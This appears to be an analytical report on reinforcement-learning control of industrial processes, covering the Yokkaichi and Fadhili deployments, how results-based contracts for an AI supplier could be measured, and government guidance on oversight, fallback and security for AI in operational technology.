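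The steam figure comes from the adoption announcement by ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa (2023). According to a footnote, the comparison is with the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be only part of the column's total. If a column used 10 tonnes of steam an hour, 5 of them to maintain the level, cutting those 5 tonnes by 40 percent would save 2 tonnes, or 20 percent of the total. The announcement doesn't give the saving in tonnes or the dates of the manual operation.

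The announcement also says the same AI model remained usable after maintenance changed the plant. But Yokogawa's customer story says a new, more stable version went into use in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. Both could be true, since the old model might have worked without the revision. Still, the 35-day run and most of the year's results appear to come from different versions.

### Evidence from a single column

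The trial shows that reinforcement learning can run a real column for a long time and make product good enough to sell. It is weaker evidence of how much the AI improved on manual control, because no similar column stayed under manual control for comparison. Like Google's 30 percent saving, the 40 percent figure comes from a before-and-after comparison. Alternating weeks of AI and manual control, as the BCOOLER trials alternated days, would have given a more reliable figure.

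The quality result has a similar problem. If operators had been letting the column drift out of specification at random, once every 90 days on average, they would have had about a 68 percent chance of getting through any 35-day period without a fault. A clean run of that length would then be weak evidence that the AI was better.

The system's long use is more persuasive. Sakura said in 2026 that it had been in routine production for more than four years without problems related to the model. The plant pays for its own steam and can turn the AI off at any time, so it presumably finds the software worth keeping. But it might keep the software just for the reduced workload, so its continued use doesn't confirm the 40 percent figure.

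The comparison also doesn't show that reinforcement learning was necessary. Part of the saving may have come simply from automating two valves that people had adjusted by hand. In *Benchmark study of reinforcement learning in controlling and optimizing batch processes*, Zhu, Castillo and colleagues (2022) compared reinforcement learning with model predictive control in two simulated processes. The two methods performed similarly, but reinforcement learning needed less computation during operation. A good predictive controller might therefore have matched the AI at Yokkaichi, although the plant's earlier attempts at advanced control had failed.

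Almost all the public evidence comes from the two companies. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's article, which covers a talk at Yokogawa's user conference. The claim that the test was a world first was originally based on a Yokogawa survey. Suppliers and their customers have little reason to publicize failed trials, so the reported cases are probably better than average.

Plant staff wanted to hold the level within 2 percent of its target instead of 5, and to use the AI in the polymerization plant downstream, which they expected to be difficult. Sakura's 2026 talk was still about the one butadiene column. This leaves the case for wider use within ENEOS Materials unproven, though it doesn't show that an extension failed.

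### Fadhili and a standard product

Yokogawa began selling FKDPP as a service for its edge controllers, small industrial computers installed near the equipment (Yokogawa, 2023). A customer needs the controllers, access to the training service, software to install the trained models, and a license to run them. Yokogawa offers consulting and engineering as extras.

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, owned by the oil company Aramco. Several coordinated AI agents control the unit that removes acid gases, such as hydrogen sulfide, from natural gas. A liquid containing chemicals called amines absorbs these gases, and steam then heats the liquid to drive them off so the plant can reuse it. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* describes such units as among the most energy-intensive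 parts of a gas plant. Circulating too much amine wastes steam and pumping power, but circulating too little can leave acid gas in the treated gas.

Yokogawa again trained the AI in a simulator, then extended its control over the unit in three phases. Initially, the unit used 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam and about 5 percent less electricity, and it needed fewer manual interventions. Yokogawa said a detailed evaluation was still under way, and its announcement didn't specify the baseline. The Fadhili results are useful evidence that the method can work beyond one column, but not yet a reliable estimate of savings.

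Yokogawa has since built AI into CENTUM, the control system that both plants use. Yokogawa's announcement, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), gives November 19 as the date sales begin. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news summary, says the trained model now runs in the same controller as the PID loops, and operators can monitor it on their usual screens. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems, which means many plants could get AI control from a supplier they already have.

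The new version can also estimate product quality continuously from temperatures, pressures and flows. This could help where laboratory results take hours, though a plant would still need laboratory tests to check the estimates.

### The engineering behind one column

Putting two valves under AI control in the Yokkaichi project took 18 months, from August 2020 to February 2022. JSR supplied detailed plant information, defined the problem, assessed safety and helped connect the software. Yokogawa built and maintained the AI system. The teams met online every week, and Yokogawa commented daily on the plant's data.

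An algorithm that needs few trials removes only part of this work. Training took four hours on the water tanks, but at Yokkaichi people also had to build a simulator, decide what to reward, set limits and judge whether the AI's choices made sense. Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who helped develop FKDPP, says reward design is the key to reinforcement learning and should draw closely on knowledge of the process.

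Lumaril wants to serve many kinds of factory, and work on this scale at each one would be expensive. If four engineers worked full-time for 18 months at $250,000 a year each, one project would cost $1.5 million (the number of engineers and their annual cost are invented). Lumaril's $66 million would pay for 44 such projects, with nothing left for sales or product development.

That is probably too pessimistic. The Yokkaichi project was an early experiment as well as an installation, and work on a second column would benefit from its lessons. Ultra-Poly has ten extrusion lines at its headquarters, so a model or set of limits from one line might need only small changes to work on the next. Lumaril may also rely more on recorded data and less on a purpose-built simulator.

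Moving from plastic to grain would save less work. The software that connects to the controllers could stay largely the same, but a grain plant has its own measures of success, dangerous conditions and operators to consult. A distillation column is also easier to simulate than an extruder full of dirty scrap of unknown composition, because its physics is well understood and detailed design information is available.

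Faster training wouldn't necessarily shorten the advisory stage either. Operators have to see the AI handle the conditions that cause trouble, and faster training doesn't make those conditions occur more often. If a recycler runs car bumpers twice a month, its operators would see the AI handle them only a dozen times in six months of supervised operation.

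## How energy savings contracts pay for measured results

Lumaril says it is "paid on the throughput and yield we add". A supplier paid only this way earns nothing if its software doesn't improve the plant, which should appeal to a manager who doubts that it will. But calculating the gain requires an estimate of what the plant would have made without the software. Lumaril hasn't published what share of the gains it takes, how it estimates them, or whether customers also pay a fixed fee.

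By 2025, Intercom and Zendesk, which sell customer-service software, were also charging by result, billing for customer requests that their AI resolved. Those requests can be counted individually, though a customer who gave up may be hard to tell from one who got an answer. The extra plastic an AI helps a factory make has to be estimated, because nobody can identify which tonnes the AI added. Energy savings contracts are a closer precedent because their users have for decades had to estimate savings that can't be measured directly.

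### Repayment from savings

Under a US federal energy savings performance contract, a private contractor finances and installs equipment such as efficient lighting or heating, and the agency repays it out of the savings. Congress authorized these contracts in 1986. *Energy Savings Performance Contracts* (2015), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, counted about $12.1 billion of them at seven agencies from 1995 to 2014. The contracts can last up to 25 years. By law, an agency's combined yearly payments to the contractor and its utilities can't exceed what it would have paid for utilities without the project.

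The contractor estimates the savings and usually guarantees about 95 percent of them. If it expects a project to save $1 million a year, it might guarantee $950,000, and it receives full payment as long as the verified savings reach that amount. Lumaril's phrase suggests that it would instead take a share of every added tonne, which would give it a stronger reason to keep raising output.

Contractors typically accept the risk that their equipment performs badly, but not the risk that the agency uses it less than planned. A factory could divide the risks similarly. The supplier would lose its fee if the software chose poor settings, and the plant would bear the cost if a line stood idle for lack of orders.

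### Adjusted baseline minus actual use

No meter can measure savings directly, because they consist of energy that nobody used. EVO's *IPMVP Core Concepts*, an international protocol from the Efficiency Valuation Organization, calculates them by subtraction:

savings = adjusted baseline use − actual use

The baseline is the site's energy use before the project, and the adjustment recalculates it for conditions after the project. Suppose a factory's records show that it uses 50,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a month plus 300 for each tonne it makes. In the month before it installs new motors, it makes 1,000 tonnes and uses 350,000 kilowatt-hours. The next month, with the new motors, it makes 1,200 tonnes and uses 375,000. The old motors would have used 410,000 kilowatt-hours to make 1,200 tonnes, so the new ones have saved 35,000.

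Production and weather vary all the time, so the two sides can agree in advance on a formula to adjust for them. EVO calls these routine adjustments. Non-routine adjustments cover changes in conditions that both sides assumed would stay fixed, such as the number of shifts, and engineers have to calculate each one separately. At a plastic recycler, a formula might handle damp scrap, but a decision to start accepting car bumpers would need a new calculation, which the two sides could more easily disagree about.

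For throughput and yield, the adjusted baseline is instead subtracted from actual output. The baseline must still be measured before the project begins. *M&V Guidelines 5.0* (2024), from the US Department of Energy's Federal Energy Management Program (FEMP), warns that nobody can re-evaluate a baseline after the project is in place, because the old conditions no longer exist.

The guidelines also recommend reviewing 12 to 36 months of past bills for anomalies and seasonal changes. A factory's baseline needs similar care, since managers may be most willing to try new software after a period of low output. If a line normally makes 9 tonnes an hour but made 8.7 in the quarter before the contract, a baseline from that quarter would credit the supplier with 0.3 tonnes an hour when output returned to normal.

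A plant that uses Monocle, Lumaril's free historian, may already have the records it needs for a baseline. The plant should keep its own copy, because those records would help determine Lumaril's fee.

The two sides also have to decide how much of the plant to measure. If staff send the cleanest scrap to the line with the AI, that line's yield will rise while the yield on other lines falls. Measuring the whole plant would catch this, but a 4 percent gain on one of ten equal lines is 0.4 percent of the plant's output. Ordinary variation could easily hide a gain that small.

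### A fee for one production line

As an invented example, suppose a line takes in 10 tonnes of material an hour at a yield of 90 percent, making 9 tonnes of product. With the AI, it takes in 10.3 tonnes an hour at 91 percent and makes 9.373 tonnes. Under the contract, each added tonne is worth $200 and the supplier gets 25 percent of that value.

| | Unadjusted baseline | Baseline adjusted for better material |
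|---|---|---|
| Baseline yield | 90% | 90.5% |
| Baseline output per hour | 9.000 tonnes | 9.050 tonnes |
| Output with the AI per hour | 9.373 tonnes | 9.373 tonnes |
| Added output per hour | 0.373 tonnes | 0.323 tonnes |
| Added output in 6,000 hours | 2,238 tonnes | 1,938 tonnes |
| Value at $200 a tonne | $447,600 | $387,600 |
| Fee at 25 percent | $111,900 | $96,900 |

The right-hand column applies if the plant also started buying better raw material, which alone would have raised the yield to 90.5 percent. Half a percentage point of yield changes the fee by $15,000, or about 13 percent. Spending $40,000 a year on laboratory tests just to settle that difference would make no sense. EVO accepts this trade-off between accuracy and cost, and says measurement should normally cost little relative to the value of the savings.

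The $200 value of an added tonne is also an assumption. If product prices fell and that value dropped to $120, a fee of $111,900 would take 42 percent of the plant's gain instead of 25. Energy contracts often fix future utility prices in advance, which can help either side. Oak Ridge National Laboratory recalculated the savings of 22 federal projects in 2007 using actual prices, and found that 16 had saved more than their contractors reported and six had saved less.

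### What federal auditors found

FEMP's *Federal Energy Savings Performance Contract Project Performance Reports*, a summary archived in January 2017, reports that savings under federal contracts averaged 105 percent of the guaranteed amount. But those figures come from the contractors, and a contractor that guarantees less than it expects to save should usually exceed its guarantee.

In 14 of the 20 projects GAO examined, contractors reported savings that the agencies had not achieved. In 13 of the 14, the agency hadn't operated or maintained the equipment as agreed, and in six it had removed or abandoned some of it. The most common cause was a change to the operating hours or temperature set points of heating and cooling equipment. Where agencies could estimate the savings lost to these changes, the loss was generally negligible. The Air Force lost much more by removing equipment from a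 sewer system upgrade. The contractor still reported the $104,000 a year that the equipment would have saved, about 40 percent of the project's total.

The contractors were following their contracts, which generally didn't require them to subtract savings that the customer had prevented. GAO chose the 20 projects from about 530 to cover a range of dates, sizes and other characteristics, so the 70 percent figure can't be applied to all federal projects. GAO also didn't calculate the net effect for each project, and some equipment had saved more than expected.

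A factory contract could produce the same mismatch. Suppose operators distrust the AI's settings for dirty scrap and switch the AI off whenever a dirty load arrives. The supplier could argue that it should be paid for the output its software would have added, and the plant could reply that the settings were bad. A contract that pays only for hours when the AI was running would prevent that argument, but it would let the plant avoid fees by switching off software that worked.

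GAO reports that the Department of Energy changed its guidelines in November 2015 to require contractors' reports to estimate the savings lost through agency actions. The agency can then see how much its own decisions cost, though the estimate doesn't determine who pays for the loss.

Other auditors found that the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, checked savings poorly. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *PBS's $1.7 Billion Energy Savings Performance Contracts Are Not Achieving Energy* recommended that the agency's buildings service identify shortfalls in savings and recover the money where possible. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes an inspector general's review of contracts from 2010 to 2014. Two of the seven projects examined hadn't saved enough to cover their payments, but GSA was still paying in full.

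A guarantee protects a customer only if someone checks the results and acts on them. A small factory may find this difficult, especially if only the supplier's engineers understand the baseline model.

### Switching the AI off

A plant can avoid much of the dispute over baselines by switching the AI on and off and comparing neighboring periods. EVO cites a change in control logic as one measure that suits this test, because a site can often remove and restore it without disrupting operations. Each period must last long enough for the process to settle, and the test may need repeating in different seasons or at different production rates. If conditions are the same in both periods, the baseline needs no adjustment.

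On a recycling line, conditions will rarely be the same on any two days, so the test needs many days. It also helps to choose the "on" days at random and keep the schedule from whoever selects the scrap. The uncertainty in the measured gain is roughly:

±1.96 · s · √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here s is the typical day-to-day variation in output, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of days with the AI on and off. The formula gives a 95 percent range if each day's variation is independent of the others. Say the line in the fee example varies by 0.4 tonnes an hour from day to day, and a test shows a gain of 0.373:

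| Days on and off | Range for the gain (tonnes an hour) | Range for the yearly fee |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of each | 0.13 to 0.62 | $38,000 to $186,000 |
| 80 of each | 0.25 to 0.50 | $75,000 to $149,000 |

Testing for four times as many days cuts the uncertainty in half. The longer test can show fairly convincingly that the software does something useful, but it still can't settle a $15,000 dispute over raw material. Comparing days with similar scrap would narrow the range further.

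Testing also costs money. If the line runs around the clock, 20 days without the AI would mean losing about 179 tonnes of added output, worth about $36,000 at the contract's price. A plant could reduce that loss by testing heavily in the first few months and then switching the AI off for only a few days each season.

The comparison fails if the effects of one period carry over into the next. Some of these effects fade quickly. For example, plastic from the previous setting may still be in the barrel just after a switch. The plant can exclude such effects by leaving out data from the first hours after each switch, as the BCOOLER trials did in commercial buildings.

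Other effects last after the AI is switched off. Operators may copy its methods, as staff at Google's data centers and at Yokkaichi said they could. If they achieve half the gain on their own during the "off" days, the measured gain will be 0.187 tonnes an hour instead of 0.373, and the fee will fall by half, even though they learned the methods from the AI. Changes to control logic can cause the same error if they stay in the PLC, so switching the AI off should include restoring the old program.

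Wear can have the opposite effect on the bill. Suppose the AI runs the screw hard, and after a year the wear reduces output by 0.2 tonnes an hour whether the AI is on or off. The line now makes 8.8 tonnes an hour without the AI and 9.173 with it. The on-off test shows a gain of 0.373 tonnes an hour, but the line makes only 0.173 tonnes an hour more than it did before the AI was installed. Comparing the "off" days with the original baseline would reveal the decline, so a plant that plans on-off tests still needs records from before the installation.

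### What the fee rewards

Paying by results gives the supplier a good reason to fix its mistakes, but only those that affect the fee. Under a single price per added tonne, the supplier earns the same whether the tonne comes from higher throughput or higher yield, even though a tonne from higher throughput is usually worth less to the customer because it requires more raw material.

Suppose the line's product sells for $800 a tonne, its raw material costs $540 a tonne, and its rejects are worthless. A supplier on the same contract could choose between two ways of running it:

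| | Before the AI | Moderate speed | High speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material fed in per hour | 10 tonnes | 10.3 tonnes | 10.8 tonnes |
| Yield | 90% | 91% | 88% |
| Product per hour | 9.000 tonnes | 9.373 tonnes | 9.504 tonnes |
| Sales minus material cost per hour | $1,800 | $1,936 | $1,771 |
| Supplier's yearly fee | None | $111,900 | $151,200 |

At high speed, the plant earns less than it did before it used the AI, yet pays the supplier a bigger fee. Basing the fee on sales minus material costs would remove this conflict, though the plant would have to show the supplier its prices. A simpler fix is to pay nothing in any month when yield falls below the baseline.

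A supplier that shares gains but not losses can also earn more from a setting that is worse for the plant. For example, a cautious setting might earn the plant an extra $1,000 every day, while a risky one earns an extra $5,000 on half the days and loses $4,000 on the others, for an average gain of $500 a day. If the supplier gets 25 percent of the gains and shares none of the losses, it earns an average of $625 a day from the risky setting and $250 from the cautious one. Subtracting losses from gains before calculating the fee reduces its earnings from the risky setting to $125 a day. The supplier would still bear none of the losses that exceeded the whole year's gains.

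Some damage appears after the supplier has been paid. A customer might return a batch of pellets two months later, or a gearbox might fail in the third year. The plant could hold back part of each fee until its customers have accepted the product, and deduct the cost of extra maintenance. Faster wear may not be a reason to slow down. If running faster shortens the life of a $60,000 screw from six years to three, the plant pays an extra $10,000 a year, which a large gain in output could easily cover.

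Safety shouldn't be part of this trade-off. Output falls whenever an interlock stops the line, so a supplier paid by the tonne would earn more if the interlock tripped less often, whether because the process ran better or because someone had loosened the limit. If the software can edit control logic and the plant pays by output, someone whose pay doesn't depend on output should approve any change to a limit.

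The plant also has to sell the added output, which may be hard if it already has idle capacity. Suppose the line in the fee example has orders for only 54,000 tonnes a year, which it could already make in 6,000 hours. With the AI at moderate speed, it would finish about 239 hours sooner, and a contract based on hourly output would still charge the plant about $107,000. The plant would also use 659 fewer tonnes of raw material, saving about $356,000, which is more than the fee. Without the improvement in yield, the shorter running time would be its only benefit from the contract.

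## Government guidance on AI in industrial control systems

A supplier paid by the tonne has little reason to slow down for safety checks, so the plant has to decide which checks to require. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025, can help with that decision. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber security center wrote it with the FBI, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Its four principles are to understand the AI, consider whether the plant needs it, assign responsibility for it, and keep human oversight and a safe fallback.

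The advice is voluntary. The agencies wrote it for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. US agencies also count food and agriculture as critical infrastructure, which probably covers The Arthur Companies' grain business, but it is less clear whether a plastic recycler qualifies. Either company could make parts of the advice binding on a supplier by writing them into the contract.

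Greig (2026) reports in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* that the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, asked CISA in October for a binding directive. The proposal concerns equipment owned by federal agencies, so it wouldn't directly affect a private factory. The security firm e2e-assure warns in Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT* that industrial security already lags behind official advice.

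NIST, the NSA and CISA have since released ten practices for "super intelligence incident readiness", according to Nozomi Networks' *Applying CAISSI Super Intelligence Incident Readiness Guidance to OT*. Nozomi, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, contributed to the December 2025 guidance, as did BP, Cisco and several security suppliers.

### How the AI can fail

A model that receives wrong readings will choose wrong settings. Suppose a loose thermocouple reads 190 degrees when the barrel is at 200. A PID loop would overheat that one zone. A model that also uses the reading to choose the screw speed and die temperature would get those settings wrong too. If the plant later retrains the model on the bad readings, the error could continue after the thermocouple is fixed. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature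 sensor or their own senses.

Model drift is a loss of accuracy over time as the plant runs under conditions that weren't in the training data. For example, a model might learn that an extruder makes 8 kilograms an hour for each turn per minute of the screw, and so predict 480 kilograms an hour at 60 turns per minute. A year later the screw has worn, and the line makes only 456. If output normally varies by about 20 kilograms an hour from run to run, one low run could be chance. But the average of 25 runs should vary by only about 4 kilograms, so an average shortfall of 24 would be a clear sign of drift.

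Retraining would correct the prediction, but the plant might run for years with a worn screw because the software would treat it as normal. Someone should look for the cause of the drift before approving a new model.

AI that raises alarms can also wear out the people who respond to them. The agencies advise owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a monitor makes 10,000 checks, and 10 of them involve a real fault. If it catches 95 percent of the faults and raises a false alarm in 2 percent of the other checks, it produces about 200 false alarms and 9 or 10 real ones. Fewer than one alarm in twenty is real, so operators may start ignoring all of them.

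Skill loss is harder to notice because it may not matter until the AI stops working. Before the AI took over the column at Yokkaichi, operators adjusted the column's valves about every 15 minutes during a 12-hour shift. Someone hired after the change could work there for years without making those adjustments.

Many plants might already struggle to run by hand. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organizations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The figure doesn't show that AI caused the problem, and some processes were never practical to run by hand for that long.

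Regular practice without the AI would help. Turning it off for one 12-hour shift a month would cost the line in the earlier fee example about $900 per shift in lost output. The plant could recover some of that cost by also using those shifts in its on-off test of the supplier's gains.

### Whether the plant needs AI

The agencies advise owners to check first whether an established technology would do the job. Ultra-Poly's switch from feeding plastic by volume to feeding it by weight is an example of a simpler fix. If AI still looks worthwhile, the agencies advise owners to decide what the system must achieve before they buy it. In the agencies' fictional example, an AI system must predict generator failures 30 days ahead and help cut downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent. It must also raise few false alarms and leave at least 20 percent of the network's capacity free.

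One risk of AI is the new connection into the plant. In August 2026, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against exposed PLCs (Infosecurity Magazine, *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*, 2026). Many weaknesses are basic. Greig reports that in recent attacks on hundreds of US water systems, much of the affected equipment should never have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and wasn't separated from other networks. A factory with these problems should fix them before adding another connection.

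The agencies prefer a push-based design, in which a computer inside the plant sends out copies of the data and nothing outside has standing access to the equipment. This works well for software that only analyzes readings. But software that changes settings has to send commands to the equipment, so a plant can't get the full benefit of the design if the model runs in a supplier's data center.

Running the model on a computer inside the plant would avoid sending each command over the internet. The agencies recommend asking suppliers whether they can do this. The supplier would still have to deliver updates, but the plant could open a connection for each one and close it afterward. Lumaril says its software connects directly to control systems "for data and actuation", but hasn't said where the model runs.

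A plant's data needs protection even if nobody outside the plant can send commands to its control systems. Diagrams of its network and control logic stay useful to an attacker for years. Process readings can also reveal trade secrets, and a model trained on them may retain some of that information after the plant deletes the original data.

### Who is responsible

An AI installation can involve the plant, the AI company, the maker of the control system and the contractor who connects them. If the screw motor trips the night after a software update, each might reasonably suspect one of the others. CISA and its partners recommend clearly defining each party's responsibilities and involving senior managers, control engineers and cybersecurity staff.

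Several of the government recommendations belong in the purchase contract. The supplier should list the software components in its product, explain how it uses the plant's data, and tell customers if it discovers that the AI can give bad advice or take a wrong action. The contract should also specify when the plant can turn AI features off.

Logs should record the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. Otherwise, an engineer who finds that the barrel temperature was raised at 2 a.m. can't tell whether the software or the night operator raised it. The same records would help settle a dispute over the supplier's fee.

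The agencies recommend testing AI on separate equipment first, then on a more realistic setup with real controllers, and only then in production. Owners can't ask for a certificate instead, because current international AI standards are mostly for office and business computing, and AI may not meet the strict safety standards for industrial equipment.

### Oversight and fallback

The agencies want people involved in important decisions. They urge caution with AI that directly influences control because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They advise setting performance thresholds at which the plant returns to its ordinary controls, as happened when BCOOLER broke a limit by too much. Staff need to know how to bypass the AI, and the plant's emergency procedures should cover AI failures.

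Oversight is easier when operators can see why the AI chose a setting. The University of Cambridge's *Researchers develop explainable AI that can reason, decide and act* describes CIPHER, a system that identifies production problems, explains their causes and recommends corrections. These explanations could help an operator catch a mistake, but a plausible explanation can be wrong. The agencies consider it an open question whether current explanation tools are good enough for industrial control.

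The guidance's firmest warning is that large language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions. They can invent facts, and their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input can produce different answers. Better models may make fewer errors, but an interlock has to respond the same way every time.

### Three designs

A plant owner can turn these principles into requests for evidence, with more to prove as the software gets more control.

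| Design | Evidence to request | What Lumaril has published |
|---|---|---|
| Historian that only reads data | Proof that it can't send commands, a traffic test on the plant's oldest controllers, and a list of where the data goes | A short description of Monocle |
| Software that changes set points within fixed limits | The limits, the device that enforces them, results for each material, and a demonstration of the fallback | That its software adjusts set points directly |
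| Software that rewrites control logic | Every proposed edit, test results, the name of the approver, and a successful restoration of the old program | That its software updates control logic |

For a historian such as Monocle, the owner should find out whether "read-only" is a setting that an administrator can change or a hardware limit that makes commands impossible. Even reading can require two-way traffic, because a historian that polls a PLC has to send it a request. The plant can still place a one-way link between the historian and the outside world. If a language model answers questions about the data, engineers should test it on past stoppages whose causes they know.

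The PLC or another device that the AI can't alter should enforce the limits on software that changes set points. A permitted range isn't always enough. If the range for screw speed is 40 to 70 turns a minute, the software could jump from one end to the other every five minutes and stay within it. A limit on the size of each change, such as 2 turns a minute, would prevent that. Slowing from 60 turns a minute to 45 would then take eight changes, or about 40 minutes, so the plant would need to check that this is fast enough when damp scrap arrives.

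The owner should also ask for a demonstration of the fallback. An engineer could disconnect the AI's computer during a supervised run, then check which settings the PLC uses and how long the operators take to notice. Running the test with both film and car bumpers would show whether the fallback settings suit both products.

The guidance doesn't rule out software that rewrites control logic. CISA and its partners recommend adding points where a person must intervene, triggered by safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or a change in the equipment's state. On an extruder, this could mean new code loads only after an operator stops the screw and an engineer approves the edit.

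A virtual controller, which runs the control program on an ordinary computer, can make testing much faster. A program with 12 true-or-false conditions has 4,096 possible combinations, which a computer could test in about 68 minutes at one second each. But the order and timing of events matter too. Testing the rule that keeps the screw off until the barrel has been hot for twenty minutes requires simulating those twenty minutes, including a case where one zone briefly cools in the nineteenth minute. Tests on a virtual controller also won't show how the plastic behaves unless they include a model of the process.

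Lumaril's website contains nothing on limits, testing, fallback or security. Short sales pages often omit such details, and Lumaril may share them privately with customers. A buyer should ask for them before connecting anything that can send a command.

### When approval costs too much

The guidance gives less attention to the risks of leaving people in charge. Operators mistype numbers, miss changes in the material and get tired. They can also reject good decisions. At Yokkaichi, operators there asked several times whether they could stop an AI that went on to complete its 35-day run without a fault.

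Operators and control software are hard to compare fairly. Suppose an operator changes the screw speed four times in a 12-hour shift and gets 1 percent of the changes wrong, while software makes a decision every five minutes, or 144 per shift, and gets 0.1 percent wrong. The software's error rate is a tenth of the operator's, but on average it makes more than three times as many mistakes per shift. However, the operator's count leaves out the times when the speed should have changed and didn't. A plant would learn more by comparing the amount of good product, stoppages and damage over the same number of hours.

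Approval also takes time. If the best setting changes every T minutes and approval takes d minutes, with d less than T, the plant keeps roughly this share of the benefit:

1 − d/T

When the kind of scrap changes every 30 minutes, a 10-minute approval loses a third of the benefit of a new setting, compared with just over 1 percent for 12-hour batches. If approval takes longer than the conditions last, the new setting is already out of date when it arrives and could do more harm than no change.

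At one decision every five minutes, spending two minutes on each approval would also take 9.6 hours of labor a day. People working at that pace would probably approve most changes without checking them.

Fixed limits and automatic fallback are therefore better safeguards than individual approval for frequent, small changes. The plant could let the software change the screw speed by up to 2 turns on familiar material, and require approval for larger changes or unfamiliar material. This is compatible with the agencies' advice to limit AI control without a person involved, although they would probably want more supervision at a chemical plant than at a recycler that can remelt faulty product.

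The argument for speed is much weaker for control logic. If an edit would improve output for a year, waiting a day for tests and an engineer's approval loses less than 0.3 percent of the benefit.
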